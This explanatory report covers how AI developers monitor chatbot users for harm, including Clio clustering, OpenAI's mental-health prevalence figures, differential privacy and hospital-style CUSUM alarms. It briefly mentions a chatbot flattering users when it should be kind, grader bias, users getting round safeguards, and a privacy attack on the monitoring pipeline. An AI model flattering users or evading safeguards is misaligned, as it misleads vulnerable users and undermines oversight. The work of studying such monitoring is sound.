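Some of these tricks are fairly easy to prevent. Developers can send questionnaires at random times, regardless of when people use the chatbot, and keep the scores out of its training. They can also analyze everyone assigned in the trial, including those who left. They would still be wise to check a second measure that nobody is trying to improve. In psychotherapy, feedback looked more beneficial on the questionnaire that guided treatment than on separate ones, so even well-meaning use of a measure may inflate its scores. If a chatbot's users reported steadily better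 moods while their hospital admissions rose, the company would have good reason to distrust the questionnaire.

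## How do developers study real conversations, and what does privacy allow?

Developers already hold a huge number of conversations that show how people use their chatbots. Staff can't read millions of messages a day, and many users would object if they tried. AI models therefore do most of the reading, and staff look at the results. Some systems sort conversations by subject to show which subjects come up, while others count signs of a particular harm, such as talk of suicide.

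### Sorting conversations to see what turns up

The best-documented sorting system is Anthropic's Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations, such as a million from eight days in October 2024.
2. A small AI model answers set questions about each conversation, for example what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
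3. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and uses these to sort the conversations into groups called *clusters*. There can be thousands of them.
4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
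6. Another model checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still reveal something private.
7. Clio arranges the surviving clusters under broader headings.

Clio shows an analyst a map or tree of cluster titles and descriptions, with the size of each cluster and facts such as how many of its conversations were in Spanish. The analyst cannot open the conversations. The researchers ran Clio on a public dataset in which one user asked why their crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. Clio put this conversation under "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". The estimated cost of processing 100,000 conversations was about $49.

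Clio can find things that nobody was looking for. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's other safety tools, which had been flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful.

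### How far to trust the clusters

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which may also have spoiled some of the test conversations.

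People who checked some of the steps by hand judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. The errors in the summaries were mainly in long conversations that covered several topics, where some of the user's requests were left out. This makes the summaries less suited to finding harm that builds up over hundreds of messages.

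All these figures concern topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that nobody validated Clio's accuracy at judging a user's emotional state or the chatbot's behaviour, and that researchers should not cite the published figures to support such judgements. Sorting by topic can also hide a problem. Allan Brooks spent weeks discussing a new form of mathematics with ChatGPT, and a system like Clio might well have grouped those conversations under mathematical theories.

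Clio is likely to miss rare problems entirely. If a dangerous pattern occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 examples. If the minimum cluster size were 50, Clio would drop them even if it had put them all in one cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

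Anthropic avoids part of this problem when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. In those runs it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. These runs are better suited to finding dangerous users than research runs are, but they protect users' privacy less.

### What Anthropic has built on Clio

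Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing the text. The Stanford team found that in more than half of its conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, such as work that affects others or is hard to undo. Early results from Oxford suggest that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Such a correlation can't show whether Claude's warmth improved users' mood or cheerful users drew warmer replies.

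Anthropic also uses the system to measure how common certain kinds of requests are. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations, and requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. In a sample of 250,000, 0.002% is five conversations, so a few more or fewer would change the rate considerably.

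Cluster sizes are a poor basis for such rates anyway. According to the appendix, two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and one topic may be split across several clusters because Claude worded its summaries differently. The appendix recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category contains.

### Counting a harm that already has a name

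Classifiers, like those Adler ran on Brooks's transcript, detect things defined in advance, so they will miss any harm that nobody thought to define. They can produce a rate that the developer can track over time if the definition stays the same.

The best-known figures of this kind are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI wrote detailed guides to three kinds of sensitive conversation, had outside mental health experts review the guides, and estimated how often each kind occurred.

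| What OpenAI counted | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide: explicit signs of possible planning or intent (users); explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

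These percentages are small, but even with the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users OpenAI had reported that spring, 0.15% is 750,000 people a week. Adding up the three rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one kind of sign.

The figures describe what people wrote, so they can't show what illnesses people had or whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. The count will leave out people who hide their distress and could mistakenly include a novelist working on a scene about suicide.

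OpenAI warns that small differences in how such rare cases are measured can change the results a lot. For example, suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag about 0.16% of users, more than twice the true rate, and only 36% of those flagged would be real cases. OpenAI's announcement does not give the detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell how far off the estimates might be.

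OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of these three rates, although it released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. It has regularly published other data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, which could reflect either benefit or dependence. If new estimates of distress appear, they may not be comparable with the old ones, because OpenAI expects to keep changing its definitions and tools.

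### Where the developer's judgement comes back in

These systems process far more evidence than a therapist can remember, but the developer still decides which problems to look for. OpenAI began with psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. Those are sensible priorities, and clinicians agreed with them, but they might not cover someone whose marriage was deteriorating because of a chatbot's advice.

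The wording of the questions also affects the results. According to Anthropic's appendix, if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour titles that clearly describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". These errors make Claude look worse, but a developer could just as easily make its product look better by asking only about extreme harm.

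Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the conversations behind the results. The outside teams tested their questions on a public dataset, where they could check the answers. But people use Claude differently from the way the public dataset reflects, and some questions that had worked well in testing produced misleading categories. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

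The developer's own model usually does the grading too. Claude summarises the conversations, names the clusters and checks them for private details. It also wrote the artificial conversations used to test Clio's accuracy. If Claude tends to flatter users when it should be kind, it may also grade flattering replies as kind.

OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT improved has a similar weakness. An automated test of difficult mental health conversations rated 92% of the new model's replies as acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version. But OpenAI explains in a technical addendum that it built the test around cases its existing models had handled badly. The old model was therefore bound to score poorly, and a new model that was no better overall, but made different mistakes, would have seemed to improve. (Patients who start therapy at their worst create the same illusion.)

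Clinicians from outside the company judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. That is a smaller gain than the company found, but the company compared the model with its immediate predecessor. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, so even experts often differ on what a good reply is. None of these measures shows whether users were safer afterwards.

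Finally, the developer decides what to release. Anthropic's agreements left the outside teams free to report embarrassing findings, but its staff had the final say on which data the teams received. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly because the descriptions showed how users had got round safeguards. That reason is defensible, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of it.

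### Why following people is harder than counting conversations

A developer needs only a running total to count suicidal messages, but it has to link a person's records over time to notice someone like Mia, the invented user whose loneliness rose over four weeks.

Anthropic's research system avoids making that connection. Each study uses a new random sample from a different period, which makes it hard to identify someone by combining results. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy rules if it ever supported research that followed people over time.

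OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that only become clear over time. So far, they cover only self-harm and harm to others. Users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and those written without them. That result doesn't show how people would feel about a chatbot keeping track of their worst moments.

A system may leak private information even if it doesn't track individuals. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. The paper assumed an attacker who could add conversations to the sample and who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, an attacker who guessed only when confident could name the patient's disease in 17% of cases and made no wrong guesses. With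 another company's models, the figure was 65%.

These attacks used samples of about 1,000 conversations. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, only 2% of patients remained vulnerable, even to an attacker who knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was taking place or what its research question was. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's plans. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the data Anthropic was about to release, and failed. The danger to an ordinary user looks small at present, but it could grow if the attack becomes practical.

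Developers cannot study some conversations because many businesses insist on *zero data retention*, under which the developer analyses their prompts and replies and then discards them. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a retention requirement for its newest models that applied even to these customers. That September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a replacement for the requirement, which stores the records in cloud storage the customer controls. The technology news site The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

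Under Anthropic's new arrangement, automated warnings go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The system checks for misuse such as fraud and hacking, not for harm to employees or patients. Anthropic also excluded business customers from the results in the Clio paper and from the 2026 trial with outside researchers. If a hospital or the owner of a companionship app builds a chatbot on Claude and keeps the records itself, it may be the only one able to study the chatbot's users.

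People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think somebody is watching. Tamkin and colleagues admit that some users might find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. Such a loss of trust would deprive people of help and distort the measurements. If troubled users stopped mentioning suicide, the rate of suicidal messages would fall and the chatbot would appear to have become safer.

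### Four ways to learn more at less cost to privacy

| Method | What it can show | What users give up | Who or what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting panel | How the same people change over months | Answers linked to their use of the chatbot | People who would refuse to join |
| Donated transcripts | What the chatbot wrote before things went wrong | Everything in the conversation | People who don't realise they were harmed |
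| Statistics with added noise | How common a sign is among all users | Very little | Small groups |
| Questionnaires held by a third party | Whether heavy users or users of one version do worse | Answers that the developer never sees | People who don't reply |

Anthropic has the beginnings of a consenting panel. It interviews users through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer and tells participants that it may combine their answers with grouped summaries of how they use Claude. If someone takes part in more than one study, it may also compare their answers over time. If Anthropic regularly asked participants about their sleep, mood and relationships, it could measure deterioration. But Anthropic would hold all the data, and people in crisis may be the least likely to volunteer.

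Donated transcripts are best for working out how a particular harm came about, as when Brooks gave his to Adler. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes permanent systems through which people report problems, with the transcript if necessary, so that the operator can look for patterns. The operator could be the developer, a client such as a hospital, or an outside body. Unlike Clio, such a system shows what users objected to. It can't show how common a problem is, because most people never report anything. Transcripts contain details about partners, colleagues and children who never agreed to share them.

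Developers usually protect people in published figures with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each figure so that including or leaving out any one person hardly affects what the public sees. A setting called ε (epsilon) limits that effect. One person's presence can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, and the noise added to a simple count of people is typically about √2 ÷ ε. With ε = 0.1, the probability changes by no more than about 11%, and the noise is typically about 14 people.

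An error of 14 would hardly matter if 1,500 of a million users showed signs of suicidal planning, but it would make the published figure useless if eight users in a small group did. The protection also weakens as more figures are published about the same people. After 52 weekly figures, the total ε could reach 5.2, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 180. Tamkin and colleagues say that noise is also hard to apply to Clio's written descriptions, although Annamalai and colleagues cite a newer system, Urania, that offers formal privacy guarantees.

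A third party, such as a university, could hold the questionnaires instead. The university would recruit users and give each of them a random code. For each code, the developer would send the university the hours of use and the chatbot version, but no conversations. The university would match these with the questionnaire answers and return only averages for large groups, so the developer would never learn who was depressed. The university could detect Mia's worsening loneliness this way, but it would need donated transcripts or follow-up interviews to explain it.

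### When monitoring finds someone in danger

Therapists sometimes have to break confidentiality. In California, the state Supreme Court's 1976 Tarasoff ruling requires them to take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens, an obligation often called the *duty to warn*. Users may make the same confessions to a chatbot, although the company that runs it is not a therapist.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes one of the hardest kinds of case. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. After Rottenberg died, her mother spoke publicly about what had happened. The people who could have helped her did not know about the suicidal thoughts recorded in her ChatGPT conversations.

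If a classifier had flagged her messages, OpenAI could have shown her a crisis line, asked a person to review the conversation, or contacted her family or the emergency services. Contacting someone might have saved her, but it might also have led her, or others who heard about it, to tell nobody about their suicidal thoughts. She was an adult, and people sometimes have good reasons to keep those thoughts from their families, such as an abusive partner.

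The number of users involved makes the choice harder. If 750,000 people a week show signs of suicidal planning and each case takes a reviewer ten minutes, OpenAI would need more than 3,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read. Many of the flags would also be false alarms, and an unexpected police visit could frighten or endanger those users.

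A company can still offer immediate help to everyone it flags, because showing a helpline number by mistake does little damage. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do this and moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. A company should also keep trained staff ready to respond within minutes or hours to the much smaller number of people who describe a definite plan. It should tell users beforehand when it would contact someone, as therapists do at the start of treatment, and could let them name a person to call.

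A company that promises to warn people must make sure the warnings work. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT's protections for teenagers did not alert parents. An alert system that fails may be worse than having none if parents become less watchful because they expect to be told of any danger.

If companies had a duty only when they knew about a danger, they would have a reason not to look for it. Before OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of self-harm, it could have truthfully said that it didn't know who was at risk. Under a better rule, any company with a large consumer chatbot would have to make a reasonable effort to detect such cases and would be judged on how it responded. Courts may soon have to consider what duties these companies have to their users, since OpenAI reports that a California court has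 combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

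## How large must monitoring be to detect a rare harm?

Anyone who monitors a service has to distinguish a real rise in harm from chance. Hospital statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, partly because of two British scandals in which the deaths were on record years before anyone acted. Too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and Harold Shipman, a family doctor in a town near Manchester, murdered more than 200 of his patients.

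### Bristol and Shipman

According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001), 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English centre. The Inquiry also reported that the unit doctors' own annual report gave a death rate of 37.9% for this age group in 1988, when the latest national figure was 22%. One surgeon told the Inquiry that his logbook helped him recognise problems early. The Inquiry concluded that Bristol was "awash with data" but that its clinicians "had no one to satisfy but themselves".

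Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) reanalysed the Bristol results in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, using a test that adds up the evidence as it arrives. They found that the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 edition of the UK Cardiac Surgical Register, a national collection of surgeons' results, was published.

The register failed to prevent the deaths. The Nuffield Trust (2017) explains that the register missed some deaths, left out hospitals' names and did not adjust for how ill each child was, so clinicians at a unit with poor results could say that their patients were sicker. Some Bristol clinicians did, but the Inquiry found that sicker patients could not account for the difference.

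The same test could have flagged Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison. The earlier date is 13 years before his arrest, and nearly 200 of his confirmed and probable victims died after it. But *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) calls this detection only theoretical, because nobody had death rates for individual family doctors. The researchers also knew which doctor to examine, whereas a real monitoring system would have had to pick him out from about 27,000.

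A pilot study tried this with 1,009 doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. The study's published report, *Following Shipman*, counts 33 doctors who crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best show 12, presumably because their charts used a different setting. Besides Shipman, the 12 were doctors with many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. The pilot's alarm would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about Shipman, according to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later investigation into the deaths of babies at an English hospital. This estimate is more realistic than 13 years, and an alarm at that point would still have been early enough to save lives.

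### The cumulative sum test

The pilot used a *cumulative sum test*, which keeps a running score. Each harmful outcome raises the score, each harmless one lowers it slightly, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a limit. Someone must first choose the normal rate of harm and the increase worth detecting. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, note that people who monitor surgery commonly choose a doubling.

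An illustrative chatbot shows how this works. Assume that 0.15% of its users normally suffer a certain harm in a given month. (This is the share of weekly users in whom OpenAI estimated explicit signs of suicidal planning, though such signs are not in themselves harm caused by a chatbot.) To detect a doubling to 0.3%, the scores are the logarithms of how much likelier each result is at the higher rate. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the formulas:

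- Each case adds ln(0.003 ÷ 0.0015) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.
- Each non-case adds ln(0.997 ÷ 0.9985) ≈ −0.0015, which is a small subtraction.

At the normal rate, 10,000 users include about 15 cases. These add 10.4 points and the other users subtract 15, so the score tends to fall. At the doubled rate there are 30 cases, which add 20.8 points, and the score rises by about 5.8. With the alarm set at 5 points, the developer would detect a true doubling after roughly 8,600 users, when there would be about 26 cases instead of 13.

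The score never goes below zero. Without this rule, a long run of good results would build up credit and hide a later run of bad ones. Steiner and Woodall simulated a surgeon with a 10% death rate who operated on 93 patients and then lost the next six in a row. The cumulative sum test signalled every time. A chart of expected minus observed deaths, which allows credit to build up, signalled in only 32% of the simulations.

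The ability to detect a harm depends on the expected number of cases rather than the number of users. If the harm were a hundred times rarer, detecting a doubling in its rate would take about 860,000 users. This count includes only users whose outcomes the developer learns. If one in a hundred users answers a questionnaire, getting the 8,600 answers needed for the more common harm also takes 860,000 users.

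### False alarms

Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004) explain in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* that any test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm. The useful measure is how long this usually takes. The table gives approximate, illustrative figures for the same chatbot.

| Alarm set at | Users needed to find a true doubling | Average number of users before a false alarm |
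|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,200 | 46,000 |
| 5 | 8,600 | 390,000 |
| 7 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 12 | 21,000 | 450 million |

Raising the limit delays detection proportionally, but each extra point makes false alarms nearly three times as rare. Large developers can therefore use a higher limit. If a company learned the outcomes of a million users a week, a limit of 5 would produce a false alarm about every three days. A limit of 12 would produce one about every eight or nine years, and the company would still detect a doubling within a day. A surgeon with 200 patients a year can't wait for 21,000 of them and has to accept more frequent false alarms.

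These calculations assume that somebody chose the test before seeing the results. Poloniecki and colleagues applied seven tests to data on 371 heart transplants at St George's Hospital in London, which had suspended its programme in 2000 because of concern about deaths. Six tests indicated a high death rate at some point in the series, but only three did at the end. If people choose a test because the latest results look bad, they cannot calculate how likely it is to give a false alarm. A developer that chooses its test after seeing reassuring results is more likely to miss a real harm.

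### Small increases

A rise from 0.15% to 0.18% would be much harder to detect than a doubling. The test described above would usually miss it, because its score tends to rise only when the rate is above about 0.22%. A developer could set the test for a smaller increase, but the test would then need more users and a very accurate estimate of the normal rate.

An A/B test doesn't need to know the normal rate, because it compares two groups at the same time. The number of users it needs in each group is approximately:

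n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% takes about 287,000 users in each group, while detecting a doubling to 0.3% takes about 15,700. Most of this gap in sample size comes from the last term, because halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of users required.

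The OpenAI and MIT trial of chatbot use had 981 participants, so we would expect only one or two cases of a harm this rare among them. A developer could easily assign 574,000 users to two versions, but getting them all to report how they fared would be much harder. The increase is still worth detecting, because an extra 0.03% of 100 million users is 30,000 people.

One way around this is to measure something that everyone has, such as a loneliness score. Detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in the average takes about 6,300 people per group by the usual formula. Such a shift might be an early sign of more serious harm, or it might be harmless. The average could stay level while a few people got much worse.

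### When a classifier does the counting

As with the alarms about therapy patients, a classifier's false alarms can outnumber the rare cases it finds. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are true cases, and a classifier detects 90% of them. The table shows two illustrative false-positive rates (the share of unaffected users the classifier flags).

| False-positive rate | True cases flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are correct |
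|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |

False flags also distort the trend. If the true cases doubled to 3,000, the classifier with the 1% false-positive rate would flag 12,670 people instead of 11,335, an increase of only 12%. A rise in that rate to 1.13% would produce the same increase with no extra harm. This might happen if more users talked about a television drama that deals with suicide.

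People can check a random sample of the flagged conversations to estimate how many flags are correct. Estimating how many cases the classifier misses is harder, because the 150 missed cases are scattered among almost 989,000 unflagged users, or about one in 6,600. Checking a few hundred of those users would probably find no missed cases.

Timing matters as well as accuracy. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) evaluates monitors by their false-alarm rate, the share of unsafe conversations they catch, and how far into the conversation the alarm comes. A monitor that flags a dangerous conversation only at its last message can help measure the problem, but it is too late to interrupt the conversation.

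### When the users change

A rise in recorded harm may reflect different users, more users or better reporting. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to count American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, based on matching entries in a public incident database. Nearly all of the increase must have come from three composite reports, which described many users. The researchers therefore recommend estimating harm and exposure separately before interpreting a trend. They also warn against treating missing data as a sign that no harm occurred.

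Even the rate of harm per user can mislead. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users come to it with personal troubles, and 0.6% of them are harmed, compared with 0.1% of other users. The overall rate is 0.15%. If an advertising campaign doubles the first group's share to 20%, the overall rate rises to 0.2%, even though the chatbot is no more dangerous to either group.

Hospital monitors deal with this through *risk adjustment*. They estimate each patient's chance of dying from facts such as age and illness, and use that estimate in place of a single normal rate. The death of a patient with a 40% risk then adds less to the score than the death of one with a 1% risk. An AI developer could adjust for age, earlier questionnaire scores or the reason someone signed up, but it should use only facts from before the person began using the chatbot. If the chatbot makes people depressed, adjusting for how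 depressed they are now will hide that harm.

Differences between users can be the true explanation for an alarm, as with the care homes in the Shipman pilot, or an excuse. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how death rates at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, triggered alarms from mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed errors in how it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found a sustained excess of deaths.

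### Small groups and thousands of tests

Bristol's overall death rate hid large differences between operations. In *An initial synthesis of statistical sources*, Spiegelhalter (1999) found that from 1991 to early 1995, 14% of children died after open-heart surgery there, compared with 7% at other centres. For one group of operations, mostly to correct the position of the heart's main arteries, the rates were 58% at Bristol and 10% elsewhere. For operations to close a hole between the heart's lower chambers, the rates were 1% at Bristol and 5% elsewhere.

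But the data are also least reliable for small groups. The 58% came from hospital administrative records. In the surgeons' register, which covered a longer period, the death rates for the same group of operations were 19% at Bristol and 13% elsewhere. The two sources agreed much more closely on the total.

A chatbot's average could hide a badly affected group in the same way. Among 100,000 users with a normal rate of 0.15%, we would expect 150 cases, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 12. If the rate rises tenfold among 1,000 teenagers in that population, the total increases by only 13 or 14, which looks like chance. Counting the teenagers separately would show 15 cases where one or two would be normal.

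Testing every group separately multiplies the false alarms. Monitoring 50 harms in 200 groups takes 10,000 tests. If 40 of them concern real problems, a 5% significance level would produce about 500 false alarms. At a level of 0.1%, there would be about 10. If the tests also caught 32 of the real problems, roughly a quarter of all alarms would be false. Statisticians call this share the *false discovery rate*. It makes more sense to control this rate than to try to avoid every false alarm, which would require a significance level so strict that the tests would miss many real problems.

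England's health regulator has done this on a larger scale. Its system could run around 200,000 cumulative sum tests at a time, covering about 1,200 types of patient in 160 hospital trusts. It produced about 30 alarms a quarter. Of 85 alarms between August 2007 and July 2008, including some from a university team, the regulator pursued 42 with the hospitals after checking for data errors and differences between patients. In 2009–10, about 30% of alarms led to a hospital improvement plan. A fairly small team could handle that many alarms, but the figures don't show how many problems the system missed.

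### When the model changes

An AI developer can replace its whole product overnight, whereas surgeons change their methods gradually. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists model updates among the changes that can shift the baseline against which an alarm measures departures. Monitoring tools may then stop working properly. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested this with small models that answered multiple-choice questions, aiming to miss the right answer no more than 10% of the time. After a switch to a smaller model, the miss rate rose to 16.4% with settings based on the old model, but was 9.9% with new settings based on fresh data. The experiment did not involve harm to users, but a classifier tuned on one chatbot's replies could go wrong in a similar way on another's.

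A developer should therefore recheck its classifier after each update, but it shouldn't automatically accept the new rate of harm as normal. If an update doubles the rate and the developer resets its baseline to match, the monitoring won't flag the increase. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend comparing each hospital both with its own past and with other hospitals. For a chatbot, the second comparison could be with users who still have the old version.

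A short baseline can also mislead. One English hospital trust had 37 cases of the drug-resistant infection MRSA in one year and 23 in the next. The government based the trust's targets on the second year. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its targets, probably because it had been lucky in the baseline year. If the baseline for a chatbot were an unusually bad fortnight after launch, later harm could look acceptable.

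At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates a year, each version lasts about ten weeks. A harm that takes three months to develop would appear only after the next version had replaced the one that caused it. To trace it, the developer would need a record of which versions each person had used.

### When there are no cases

If none of n users suffers a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. This *rule of three* gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, which is the rate p that would produce no cases 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 users without a case, the rate could be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 people among 100 million users. The rule assumes that the monitors would have noticed every case. If they would have noticed only one in ten, the limit is ten times as high.

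This offers little reassurance about catastrophic harms. Suppose that a chatbot has answered 100 million questions about microbiology and nobody has used the answers to start an epidemic. That record is still compatible with a rate of one epidemic for every 33 million questions, and it doesn't measure the risk from a more capable model released next month. The cumulative sum test's score rises only when cases occur, so with an alarm at 5, the test could not go off until at least eight epidemics had occurred.

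Delay also makes harms hard to detect. If heavy use of chatbots in childhood impaired people's ability to form friendships as adults, the cases would appear after 10 or 15 years, when the models responsible were long out of use and few people had grown up without chatbots for comparison. Developers can watch for earlier signs, such as children spending less time with friends, but they would have to act before knowing whether those signs led to lasting harm.

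Pre-release evaluation remains necessary for both kinds of harm, especially catastrophes. Testers can make thousands of dangerous requests themselves and see whether the model helps, instead of waiting for a rare malicious user. They can also measure, without anyone coming to harm, whether the model gives novices abilities they would otherwise lack. The rule of three applies to these tests too. If 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Real attackers may also try methods the testers never thought of.

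## Who should hold the outcome data and act on an alarm?

At Bristol, the children's deaths were on record for years before anyone acted. Even with excellent data and well-chosen statistical tests, an AI company could repeat that failure if nobody outside it saw the results or had a duty to respond. Someone has to collect the data, look at individual records, publish the findings and act on an alarm. A developer could do all of this alone or share the work with its business customers, outside researchers and the government.

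### The people who already have the data

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes information about where a model is in use, how people use it and what effects it has. Different organisations usually hold these three kinds of information. Suppose a company builds a homework app on another company's language model. The model's developer knows that the app uses its model, and the app company has the children's conversations. But schools have the exam marks, and parents know whether a child has stopped seeing friends.

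Sharing the first kind of information has a precedent. Britain's Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies and publishes them for economic research. Stein and Dunlop would like regulators to receive similar data on which industries depend on which models.

Information about use is more sensitive. They warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. A regulator could avoid reading chats by asking for counts or group averages, which are enough to reveal a rise in harm.

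Information about effects is the hardest to get, because schools and families have no routine way to send it to anyone. Stein and Dunlop want companies and public bodies to share detailed incident reports, and researchers to study wider effects, such as those on employment. Under their proposal, governments would make monitoring compulsory and give approved outsiders access, and each large company would put a senior employee in charge.

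Monitoring has had mixed results in other industries. According to Stein and Dunlop, investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is paired with standard corrective actions.

### Reports from the people affected

The reporting systems that Dai and colleagues propose would collect some of the missing information directly from the public. Someone setting one up would:

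1. choose the AI system it covers and decide who may report, such as users only or also their families
2. choose an administrator to run it
3. collect reports of particular experiences
4. combine the reports over time and look for patterns
5. act when the pattern meets a condition, for example by restoring an earlier version of the model.

Who runs the monitoring affects what can be done about an alarm. A developer knows when it changed the model and can change it back, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A hospital can warn its doctors about a faulty product and press the supplier to fix it. An outside body has little information beyond the reports, but it can go to the press or the courts.

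Two American databases show why the fourth step matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond, but nobody is responsible for acting on patterns across complaints. Academics have found troubling patterns in the database, yet Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from it.

Two federal health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) and use it to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors were the first to notice cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers later used VAERS reports to show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysing the reports by age and sex from the start would have shown this sooner.

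Because many side effects go unreported, drug-safety researchers often compare reports with other reports instead of trying to calculate a rate of harm. The same method could work for a chatbot, as in this invented example:

| | All reports | Reports of stopping prescribed medicine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| Older versions | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
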